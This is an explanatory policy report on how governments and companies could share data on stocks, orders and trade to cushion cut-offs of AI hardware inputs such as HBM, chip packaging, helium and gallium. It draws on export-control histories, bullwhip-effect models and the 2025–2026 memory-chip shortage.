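# Information sharing between governments and companies to protect the supply of AI inputs

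## What AI inputs are and how access to them is cut off

AI inputs are the physical goods that artificial intelligence depends on: chips and memory, the machines that make them, the gases and metals those machines use up, and the equipment that brings electricity to data centres. AI also depends on data and skilled staff, which are outside the scope of this report. Many of these goods come from a single country, and a few from a single company. Access counts as restricted when buyers cannot get an input at any reasonable price because a government has stopped the sale, a conflict has closed the supply route, or the supplier has run out.

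Governments and companies can prepare for a cut-off by telling each other what they know about supplies, stocks and needs, as they have long done for oil. How much this helps with AI inputs is an open question. It depends partly on the structure of the supply chain, which determines what there is to know, and partly on how a cut-off happens, which determines how much time there is to respond.

### From the data centre back to the metals

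An AI accelerator is a chip built for the enormous volume of arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best known ones and relies on outside factories to make them. By late 2025, its chips provided over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) follows one such accelerator from its design to its use, and tracing that route backwards gives a fair picture of the whole supply chain.

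AI accelerators (specialised chips) are usually housed in a data centre belonging to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Each accelerator sits on a board in a rack assembled by a contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) or Wistron. The rack also needs network switches, optical links, cooling and power equipment to work, and a shortage of any of these can delay a data centre whose chips have already arrived.

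The package on that board contains several chips, though it looks like one. Advanced packaging places the logic die, the piece of silicon that computes, beside stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Nearly all leading accelerators use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a packaging process that belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. The memory in the package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of chips stacked so that data reaches the logic die fast enough. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

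TSMC also makes most of the logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that it does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship and packaged roughly eight weeks before, so a stoppage at the fabrication plant would take about four months to affect deliveries.

The plant prints its finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. A plant also needs machines for depositing, etching, cleaning and inspection from firms such as Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Marciniak points out that one class of machine can't replace another because they do different jobs. ASML in turn buys lasers and optics from specialists. These specialists are lower-tier suppliers to a chip designer such as Nvidia, meaning they supply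 its suppliers, and the final buyer often does not know who they are.

Chipmakers also need consumables. Marciniak cites OECD figures that a chip takes more than a thousand process steps to make and that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan supply silicon wafers, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply high-purity gases. One of these gases is helium, which chipmakers use in etching and other stages. Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reports that helium has no replacement.

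Metals are at the far end of the supply chain. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of making alumina from aluminium ore. Tom's Hardware notes that gallium compounds are used in power electronics and radio-frequency chips. Gallium therefore matters at least as much to the equipment around an accelerator as to the silicon die inside it. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are used in strong magnets, including those in some of the wind turbines that supply the grid.

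### How concentrated each step is

A chokepoint is a step that so few suppliers control that losing one of them stops the steps after it. Economists have a standard measure for how close a market comes to that, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

- Four suppliers with 25 per cent each: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500
- One supplier with 90 per cent and a scatter of tiny ones: 90² = 8,100, plus almost nothing

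The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when a market has a single supplier. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, placed the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026. The last column below shows the division just described.

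| Step | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

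Concentration is mild among AI models, the focus of public debate about AI monopolies, and severe among physical goods. This broad pattern is hard to dispute, but the figures are not directly comparable. The figure for models comes from a single platform that routes users' requests. More importantly, the packaging score measures concentration among firms, while the gallium score measures it among countries. China's 99 per cent share of gallium output may come from many refiners, but one authority licenses all their exports, so the country is the right unit for assessing the risk of export controls. The firm is the right unit for assessing the risk of a plant fire or a full order book, and the gallium score overstates those risks.

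Akimitsu also asks whether geology explains this concentration. Mostly it does not. China holds about half the world's rare-earth reserves, but mines 69 per cent of the output and processes 90 per cent. Gallium has no deposits of its own and is present wherever there is aluminium ore; Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Crebo-Rediker (2026), in *The Shareholder State*, sees such episodes as strategic: Chinese producers can accept low or negative returns until competitors fail, and China can then tighten supply. Whether or not this was deliberate, other countries could rebuild the capacity, but slowly. A new mine commonly takes a decade or more from discovery to first production. Gallium would be quicker, since existing alumina plants need only an added recovery circuit. During a sudden cut-off lasting weeks or months, though, the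 world has to manage with roughly the stocks and plants it already has, and better information can only help it get more out of them.

### Why losing an input is worse than paying more for it

For most of the materials in the chain, Akimitsu thinks the danger of high concentration is a shortage, rather than the high prices people usually fear. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a one per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would then add a tenth of one per cent to the cost, which no buyer would notice. Without any gallium, however, the manufacturer could not make the part at any price.

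This seems right for gases and minor metals. Their prices can stay tolerable for the buyer until the day deliveries stop, so watching prices alone is a poor safeguard. Akimitsu extends the conclusion to the whole chain, with electricity as a partial exception, but this goes too far because memory is a substantial cost. According to Epoch AI, HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four big US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent on chip components by the end of 2025, up from about half at the start of 2024. At that share, doubling the price of HBM would raise their component bill by about two-thirds. A memory shortage therefore harms buyers through higher prices as well as limited supply, and it harms those with less money first.

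Electricity does not fit the index well because no single supplier controls it. The constraint is the wait for a grid connection, which is about five years for a typical new US power plant, according to the studies Akimitsu draws on.

### How access is lost

The best documented way to cut off access to AI inputs is for a producing country to control its exports. China restricted Japan's access to critical minerals in 2010, during a maritime dispute, and has built a much wider system of export controls since 2023. The dates in the table up to October 2025 come from WITA (2025), ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* and Dawn's *What critical minerals are on China's export control list now?* (2025). The later entries come from the news reports named below the table.

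| Date | Goods | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium, germanium | Export licences |
| October 2023 | Graphite | Export licences |
| August 2024 | Antimony | Export licences, from 15 September |
| 3 December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony | Ban on exports to the United States |
| 4 February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, indium, bismuth, molybdenum | Export licences |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths | Export licences |
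| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Export licences |
| November 2025 | The measures of December 2024 and October 2025 | Suspension for about a year |
| 10 July 2026 | Helium | Temporary export ban |
| November 2026 | The measures of December 2024 and October 2025 | Suspension extended to January 2027 |

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) interprets China's 2023 and 2024 controls mainly as a response to US restrictions on chip technology, and its 2025 controls as a weapon in the wider tariff war. As of early December 2026, the harshest measures are suspended, but only until January 2027. The pause on the October 2025 rules ends on 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the pause on the ban covering gallium,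 germanium and antimony ends on 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Exporters still need case-by-case approval for the seven rare earths placed under control in April 2025, which include the magnet metals dysprosium and terbium, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. China also still forbids sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

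Export licensing can restrict supply almost as severely as a ban. Fortune (2024) found in Chinese customs data that China had exported no gallium or germanium to the United States in 2024, though for nearly all of that year the ban was not yet in place and exporters formally needed only a licence. In the three months after antimony licensing began, Chinese shipments fell by 97 per cent and prices rose by 200 per cent, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. Dawn adds that exports to Japan, India and South Korea, which no ban covered, had barely restarted by then. Buyers abroad can tell little from the published rule about how much will arrive, because that depends on individual licensing decisions they do not see.

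Conflict on a transport route cuts off access faster. On 2 March 2026, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. Qatar, which supplies a third of the world's helium according to City AM's *Not just oil*, exports it through the strait. Four months later, China stopped its helium exports to protect domestic users. This could tighten the world market further, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (2026). One restriction can lead to another in a country outside the original conflict.

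A government can also intervene directly in a supplier. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, and within days China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations.

Access can also be lost through a shortage, without any government involvement. In *AI Expansion* (July 2023), Patel, Xie and Wong traced a shortage of accelerators to one step, CoWoS packaging, and expected it to last until mid-2024. Packaging was scarce again in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big chip designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. HBM then became the scarce part. Epoch AI estimates that over 2025 as a whole, the four took more than 90 per cent of the world's packaging capacity and HBM but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Logic dies were never as scarce because phone and computer makers bought much of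 the rest of the advanced logic, and AI companies could outbid them. Where AI companies already buy nearly all of an input, as with packaging and HBM, a higher bid mostly moves the shortage from one of them to another.

For some countries the accelerator itself is the restricted input, because the United States controls its export. Nvidia needs US licences to sell the H200, a powerful model, to China, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes a senior official pressing staff to approve them faster. Chinese firms that could not legally buy the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. A new rule is aimed at this gap, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and adds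 a licence requirement for five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The US government, a likely organiser of any scheme to share information about AI inputs, is therefore also a source of the restrictions that other countries would want to be warned about.

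### What companies know and what governments know

Companies know their own stocks, orders and direct suppliers, but outsiders get little of this information. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used trade publications to estimate it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. Nvidia's annual report names its main suppliers and gives the total value of its inventory, but does not show how much of that is memory. A company that has applied for a foreign export licence also knows how long it has been waiting, so it often notices a change in licensing before its own government does.

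Governments know what crosses their borders, which licences they have granted or refused, and what their intelligence services report about other states' plans. Customs figures can expose a dependence that no single firm would see. Taiwan's chipmakers took nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). But the figure covers rare gases as a group, not helium alone, and does not show how much gas anyone has in storage. Each government also sees only its own licensing decisions, so the US and Japanese governments don't know which gallium shipments the Chinese commerce ministry will approve next month until the metal does or does not arrive.

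Some parts of the supply chain are unknown to both governments and companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes part of the hardware chain as much harder to trace than the chips because it has so many components. Akimitsu cites research by Baldwin and Freeman showing that measured exposure to foreign shocks understates true exposure because links further up the chain are hidden.

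A hypothetical case shows what governments and companies gain by combining what they know. A country's chipmakers use 100 tonnes of a gas each month, all of it imported, and imports drop to 40 tonnes a month. The government can see the drop in its customs data, but whether it matters depends on the companies' stocks, which are now falling by 60 tonnes a month. If the companies hold 120 tonnes between them, they have two months, or about 60 days of cover (how long a stock lasts at the rate it is shrinking). If they hold 600 tonnes, they have ten months, which is enough time to find another supplier. The government does not know how much they hold. Each company knows its own stock, but not its competitors' stocks or the national import figure.

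Using this kind of knowledge to protect supply takes four steps. First, companies and governments pool data on suppliers, stocks, orders and trade. Second, someone uses the data to give a warning early enough to act on. Third, companies or governments respond, for example by drawing on a reserve, switching suppliers or deciding who gets what is left. Fourth, they assess whether the response kept factories running that would otherwise have stopped.

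## When shared information eases a shortage and when it worsens one

A company that hears an input is running short usually orders more of it. Its supplier sees the bigger order, often without knowing the reason, and may plan for demand that does not exist. Sharing information affects both what buyers order and how suppliers interpret those orders. It can stabilize or disrupt a supply chain, depending largely on whether the shortage is real and who sees the figures.

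### How orders exaggerate demand

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shoppers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while the orders reaching the company swung up and down. They called this the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the final buyer back up the supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes the same pattern at Hewlett-Packard, where orders for printers varied more than customers' purchases, and orders to the company's chip division varied even more.

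Lee and colleagues trace the bullwhip effect to four habits. Buyers treat a month of strong sales as a sign of more to come and order extra. They combine small orders into one large one. They stock up when the price is low. When they expect the supplier to ration, they ask for more than they need. Earlier work, including John Sterman's experiments in the 1980s, had attributed much of the effect to human error. Lee and colleagues showed mathematically that sensible buyers, each keeping its own costs down, produce the same swings in orders. If so, training purchasing managers will do little good, and the remedy has to change what companies can see or the terms on which they buy.

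Forecasting is the easiest of these causes to quantify. Suppose a company sells about 100 units a week, waits four weeks for deliveries, and forecasts by averaging its last 12 weeks of sales. It aims to have four weeks of forecast sales, or 400 units, in stock or on order. One week it sells 112. The average rises to 101 and the target to 404, so the company orders 112 units to replace what it sold and 4 more to reach the new target, for a total of 116. Twelve weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back to 400, and the company orders only 96 units, although its customers bought 100 as usual. Orders therefore varied more than sales, ranging from 96 to 116 while sales ranged from 100 to 112.

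Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much variation this adds in general. They compare variances, a variance being the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. With L for the lead time (the number of periods an order takes to arrive) and p for the number of past periods in the average, the result is:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

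The example shows where the formula's terms come from. Twelve extra sales raised one order by 16, or 4/3 of the extra sales, and lowered a later order by 4, or 1/3 of them. Squaring the two fractions and adding them gives 16/9 + 1/9 = 1.89, the same as the formula with L = 4 and p = 12. The true figure is usually higher, because most companies also hold a safety stock and keep revising its size.

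*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, compares a supply chain in which each stage sees only the orders of the stage below with one in which every stage sees final sales. Without sharing, each stage further exaggerates the signal it receives, so the ratios multiply. For three stages with lead times of four weeks each, the result is 1.89 × 1.89 × 1.89 = 6.74. With sharing, the formula applies once, to the total lead time of 12 weeks (L = 12), and the ratio is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.0.

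Sharing reduces the swings without removing them, because each stage still adjusts its target whenever the forecast moves. How much it reduces them depends heavily on the lead time, as the same calculation shows for two and eight weeks:

| Lead time at each of three stages | Variance ratio without sharing | Variance ratio with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.68 | 2.50 |
| 4 weeks | 6.74 | 5.00 |
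| 8 weeks | 33.5 | 13.0 |

Because variance is a squared measure, these ratios overstate the benefit a factory manager would notice. Their square roots show that sharing reduces the typical swing by about 14 per cent when the lead time is four weeks and 38 per cent when it is eight. Sharing should therefore help most in industries such as chipmaking, where lead times are several months. But halving a four-week lead time helps more than sharing does, lowering the variance ratio to 2.68 rather than 5.00. Averaging demand over twice as many weeks has the same effect in the formula as halving the lead time, but it makes a company slower to notice when demand really changes.

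These figures illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI inputs. They rest on the assumptions that demand varies around a fixed average and that buyers can return what they don't want. But demand for AI chips has mostly risen, and few suppliers take chips back.

### How much sharing is worth

A different kind of model also supports the idea that speed matters more than data. *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information* (Cachon and Fisher, 2000) models one supplier serving several identical retailers, all of which pay to hold stock and pay a penalty when customers have to wait. It compares total costs when the supplier relies on orders alone with costs when it also uses the retailers' demand and stock data. The extra data lowered costs by 2.2 per cent on average. Cutting lead times nearly in half lowered them by 21 per cent, and halving batch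 sizes lowered them by 22 per cent, so Cachon and Fisher concluded that companies gain far more from moving goods faster than from exchanging more information.

This is strong evidence for a company choosing how to spend its technology budget, but it applies less directly to a supply cut-off. Demand in the model is random but its average never changes, so a supplier has little to learn that past orders have not already revealed. The model includes the costs of ordinary trade but not the cost of a factory standing idle because it lacks a gas. Most buyers of AI inputs also cannot choose faster delivery. A chip designer cannot halve the time TSMC needs to make a wafer, and no company can speed up a foreign ministry's decision on an export licence. The 2.2 per cent figure is probably too low for AI inputs, though no comparable study has measured by how much.

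Models like this one also assume that companies use the data well. Croson and Donohue tested that assumption in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), using the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer. Each orders from the next player up the chain, and both orders and deliveries arrive after a delay. In the first of two experiments, they removed the usual causes of the bullwhip effect, such as batching and price changes, and told every player the probability distribution of customer demand, but the effect persisted. Players gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered but not yet received, so they ordered more to cover shortfalls that those goods would have covered.

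The second experiment let players see the stock held at every stage. This eased the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it, according to a report on replicating the study (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023). Much of the benefit came from players far from the customer, who could see when the stages below them would need more stock and prepare for it. Lower-tier suppliers, such as makers of gases and lasers, are also far from the customer and may benefit in the same way. But the beer game doesn't include buyers competing for the same goods, as they do in a real shortage, because each stage has only one customer.

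### Ordering more than one needs

Shortage gaming means ordering more than one needs because one expects the supplier to ration. Suppose a factory has 80 units to sell and two buyers, A and B, need 50 each. The factory divides its output in proportion to orders.

| Orders | A receives | B receives | Demand the factory sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50, B 50 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| A 100, B 50 | 53 | 27 | 150 |
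| A 100, B 100 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

If A doubles its order, it gets more than it needs and B gets about half of what it needs. If B also doubles its order, each gets the same amount as before, but orders now total 200 when real demand is 100. The manufacturer might build a second production line to meet demand that doesn't exist. Or it might guess that the orders are inflated and build nothing, which would be just as wrong if they were genuine.

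Nothing in this example stops orders from escalating, because whatever one buyer orders, the other can secure its full 50 by ordering two-thirds more. Lee and colleagues add a deterrent by making the factory's output uncertain, so a buyer that orders 100 may receive all 100 and have to pay for them. They prove that even then, a buyer's best order is larger than it would be if the buyer expected no rationing. Free returns and easy cancellation weaken the deterrent.

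Sharing information about supply can help when buyers fear a shortage that doesn't exist. If the factory could really make 110 units, telling buyers so would remove their reason to inflate orders. But if output really is 80, telling them would confirm that they were right to worry. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that accurate data on production and stocks can discourage gaming over an imaginary shortage, but will not settle who goes without in a real one.

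In a real shortage, the useful information comes from buyers, who can tell the supplier how much they use, have in stock and have sold. If a factory divides its output according to last year's sales, buyers gain nothing by inflating their orders, since A and B would get 40 each whatever they asked for. General Motors has rationed scarce cars among its dealers this way. The method works badly for new or fast-growing companies, which have poor sales records, and many AI companies are both.

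Contracts can also make exaggeration costly. Lee and colleagues describe a common form in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and must then buy the amount in its final forecast. A buyer could still raise its forecast from 100 units to almost 150, but it would have to pay for them all.

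### The memory-chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

The market for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, has long been prone to these swings. Lee and colleagues noted in 1997 that it was more volatile than the computer market it serves. Manufacturers also use DRAM to build HBM, and after 2022 the big manufacturers moved production towards HBM. By autumn 2025 ordinary DRAM was scarce too. Average DRAM stocks had fallen from 31 weeks in early 2023 to eight weeks, and spot prices in September were nearly three times those of a year before, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

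The same article contains the clearest report of shortage gaming. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, said that customers were placing double and triple orders, as they had in many earlier shortages. Elektor also reports that panic buying and double ordering had returned, and that large cloud companies were buying whatever they could get at any price. These accounts are fairly weak evidence on their own, because a distributor profits when customers feel they must hurry and neither report measures how many orders were duplicates.

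The manufacturers' behaviour is better evidence. By January 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were asking buyers to disclose who their customers were and how much those customers had ordered, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). A seller in a rising market has little reason to question a large order unless it suspects that some of the demand is false. The request is also a small example of information sharing as a remedy, because it lets suppliers learn more about final demand than they can from orders alone.

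Manufacturers that check their customers separately can miss duplicate orders, even if every customer answers honestly about its own buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* notes that the three companies were investigating their customers individually. A computer maker that needs 50 units could order 50 from each of them, planning to cancel two of the orders. Each manufacturer would see a believable order with a real end customer behind it. Only someone with all three order books would see that the computer maker had ordered 150 units to meet a need for 50. A government can ask for that kind of data, as the United States did in 2021 when it requested inventory, order and sales figures from chip companies, according to Asia Business Daily.

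Gaming does not seem to have created the memory shortage, and the market looks more like the factory with 80 units than the one with 110. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent, which means the average price had risen to about four and a half times its earlier level. Some companies may hoard at such prices, but if most of the demand had been imaginary, cancellations should have appeared within a year. Instead, a Japanese distributor was refusing new customers in November because it could not fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*).

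Nobody outside the industry can say how much of the demand is false. The eight weeks of stock do not settle the question, because chips that leave a manufacturer's warehouse may go into a server or onto a customer's shelf. Large announcements are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025 would call for up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029, about twice the world's HBM output at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Because that figure is a maximum, actual orders could be much smaller, and a manufacturer deciding whether to build a plant has to guess how large they will be.

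Long contracts have since given memory makers some of the evidence of demand that better information sharing might have provided. Big AI and cloud companies have been signing agreements of three to five years, which now cover as much as 70 per cent of the large memory makers' capacity, according to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. These agreements are a more believable sign of demand than orders the customer can cancel, but they push any shortfall onto other buyers. If 70 per cent of capacity were under contract and output fell by 10 per cent, honouring every contract would cut those buyers' supply by a third. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect a larger fall, with supply from the leading manufacturers shrinking by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters.

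### How sharing can do harm

Smaller buyers were nervous well before those forecasts. KrASIA's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil* quotes a supplier's executive, who told Nikkei Asia that customers outside the AI business would be "a bit panicked" about securing enough memory. Public news of a shortage gives such buyers a reason to stock up, and the extra demand can easily exceed the original shortfall. Suppose supply of a gas will fall 5 per cent short of normal use for two months, a total shortfall of a tenth of a month's use. If every buyer responds to the announcement by adding two weeks' stock, together they will try to buy an extra half-month's use, five times the shortfall.

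Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) explains why people may give public announcements too much weight. In their model, each person has some private information and also sees a public signal. Each wants to act in line with both the facts and what everyone else does. Since everyone has seen the public signal, it is a better guide to other people's behaviour than private information. People therefore rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it affects everyone's actions.

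The distortion grows as people care more about matching each other. Let r, between 0 and 1, measure how much they care, and let α and β be the precision of the public and the private information (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). People give the public signal a weight of α / (α + (1 − r)β). If both kinds of information are equally precise, someone who cares only about the facts (r = 0) gives the public signal a weight of 0.5. With r = 0.75, the weight rises to 0.8.

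After reading a notice that gallium will be scarce, a purchasing manager may buy early even if a supplier has told them that deliveries are fine, because competitors have read the notice too and may buy up the available supply. Knowing that the notice is wrong gives the manager little protection when others are acting on it.

The model is a weaker argument against openness than it first appears. Better public information does harm only if α is less than β(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is never more than an eighth of β. As Lars Svensson pointed out in a 2006 comment, this means the public signal must be less than one-eighth as precise as what people know privately. An official notice based on companies' actual stocks should easily be more precise than that, although a rumour or an alarming headline may not be. Svensson's point is less reassuring for shortages, because Morris and Shin count the harm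 only as actions that stray from the facts. When buyers hoard, they also take goods that a factory needed that month, so even a fairly accurate announcement could do damage.

Timing probably matters more than accuracy. In early 2025, by Gonnerman's account, operators of traditional data centres were "swimming in" server memory. A warning then might have led buyers to stock up while supply was plentiful, and manufacturers to reconsider how much capacity to move to HBM. By the end of the year, with nearly every major memory maker at or close to full capacity, a warning could do little except change who got the chips. An agency that learns of a shortage late may do better to tell suppliers and the most exposed users privately than to publish. But it can't publish only good news, because buyers would soon learn to treat its silence as a warning.

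Sharing information among competitors also risks collusion. If the three makers of HBM could see each other's stocks and production plans, they could hold back output and keep prices high without meeting to agree on it. Memory prices have already become an antitrust issue, according to Yu (2026) in *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain*. Comparing order books would expose duplicate orders, but it would also make collusion easier.

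Finally, the data could reach the government that controls the input. If its export ministry learned that another country's chipmakers held 40 days of gallium, it would know roughly how long it had to delay licences before factories began to stop.

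## Choosing which inputs to watch and mapping their suppliers

Inventory figures are costly to collect and damaging if they leak, so a government should ask for them on only a few inputs. To choose those inputs, it needs a watch list that ranks inputs by how much harm a supply cut-off would cause. It also needs a map of suppliers to know which companies to ask. An agency can draft both from public data before any company shares information.

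### Scoring an input

The work starts with a finished product, such as a rack of accelerators, and traces back through everything its makers buy or use up. Each input gets a score from 1 (safe) to 4 (exposed) on each of four criteria: concentration, substitutes, the time needed to open new supply, and stocks. The cut-offs below for concentration and substitutes come from the US Department of Energy's *2023 Critical Materials Assessment*. Those for time and stocks are illustrative.

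| Score | Concentration index | Substitutes | Time to open new supply | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 2,500 | Near-perfect | Under 3 months | Over a year |
| 2 | 2,500–3,332 | Minor drawbacks | 3–12 months | 3–12 months |
| 3 | 3,333–4,999 | Major drawbacks | 1–3 years | 1–3 months |
| 4 | 5,000 or more | None | Over 3 years | Under a month |

Inputs should be ranked by the gap between how long a new supplier would take to deliver and how long existing stocks would last. Averaging the four scores would let a good score hide a bad one. If factories have 40 days of a gas in stock and a new supplier needs 90 days to deliver, they stand idle for 50 days. With 120 days in stock, they keep running even if a single company makes all the gas. Concentration then helps in judging how likely a cut-off is, and a workable substitute shortens the gap.

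Outsiders can fill in every column except stocks, so an agency should score the other three first and ask companies about stocks only for the inputs that score badly. For machines, the stock that matters is spare parts, because a machine such as a lithography tool keeps working after its maker stops selling.

### The Energy Department's method

The Energy Department first screens out materials that matter little to energy technology. It gives each material 1 to 3 points for the growth of the technology that uses it, the market share of the particular component, and the extra demand compared with current supply. It multiplies these scores by 2, 4 and 3 respectively and adds them up, with a cut-off of 22 out of 27. Gallium passed with a score of 25 (2×2 + 3×4 + 3×3) because of its use in LED lighting rather than chips.

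Materials that pass get scores from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Importance to energy" weights energy demand at 70 per cent and lack of substitutes at 30 per cent. "Supply risk" combines the five factors below. The example is a hypothetical metal that one country recovers entirely as a by-product, with plenty of capacity.

| Factor | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity compared with forecast demand | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
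| Growth of demand outside energy | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Politics and regulation in producing countries | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Dependence on other products | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Concentration among countries | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Supply risk | | | 2.3 |

A material is critical if it scores 3 or more on both scales. This metal does not qualify, even though one government could cut off the world's entire supply. If the department had major concerns about capacity (a score of 3), the total would rise to 3.1. The method therefore suits its original purpose of finding materials that the growth of electric cars and wind power might exhaust, but it is a poor guide to export bans, which take away existing capacity.

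The Department of Energy's critical materials assessment does not consider stocks, and it accounts for the time needed to open new supply only by comparing capacity with later demand. It also leaves out finished components such as high-bandwidth memory. In 2023 it excluded materials that factories use but that do not remain in the product, according to the department's *Notice of Final Determination on 2023 DOE Critical Materials List* (2023). This ruled out helium, which the department did not add to the list until October 2026, months after the Strait of Hormuz had closed.

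Besides missing helium, the screening put indium and yttrium in the lower-risk group, and China restricted exports of both in 2025. They were still on the department's combined list, because US law adds every mineral that the Interior Department considers critical. The next assessment will cover computing, including semiconductors, according to Pillsbury's *Department of Energy 2026 Critical Materials Assessment*.

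### Lists that come too late or grow too long

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which prepares the Interior Department's list, estimates losses in dollars instead of awarding points. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, simulated more than 1,200 cut-offs of 84 mineral commodities. In each, one country stops supplying the United States for a year. The model works out how far the price rises and how much other producers can add, then traces the shortage through 402 American industries. The expected loss for a mineral is the sum, over all countries, of:

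probability of the cut-off × resulting fall in US GDP

Gallium came to about $1.4 billion and germanium to $0.8 billion. Officials can compare these figures, unlike a score of 3.1, with the price of a stockpile. But the probabilities depend heavily on past events. Nassar and colleagues assigned a probability of 100 per cent to 17 restrictions that China had already announced, and took nearly all the others from machine-learning models trained on earlier trade barriers.

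Thulium shows how much the ranking depends on the assigned probabilities. It is one of five rare earths that China put under licence in October 2025, after the analysis was done. The model had assigned each of the five a probability of 40 per cent, which gave thulium an expected loss of $180 million. At 100 per cent, the expected loss would have been $452 million, and thulium would have moved into the highest risk category. The ranking therefore changes with events, although 40 per cent was a reasonable warning given that the average scenario was assigned 4 per cent.

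Helium had an expected loss of minus $1 million, meaning that the US economy would gain slightly because American producers would earn more. That may be right for the United States as a seller of helium, but it leaves out the American company whose chips come from a Taiwanese plant that uses Qatari helium. A list based on one country's imports of raw materials omits the materials used abroad to make the chips it imports, so a watch list for AI should start from the product.

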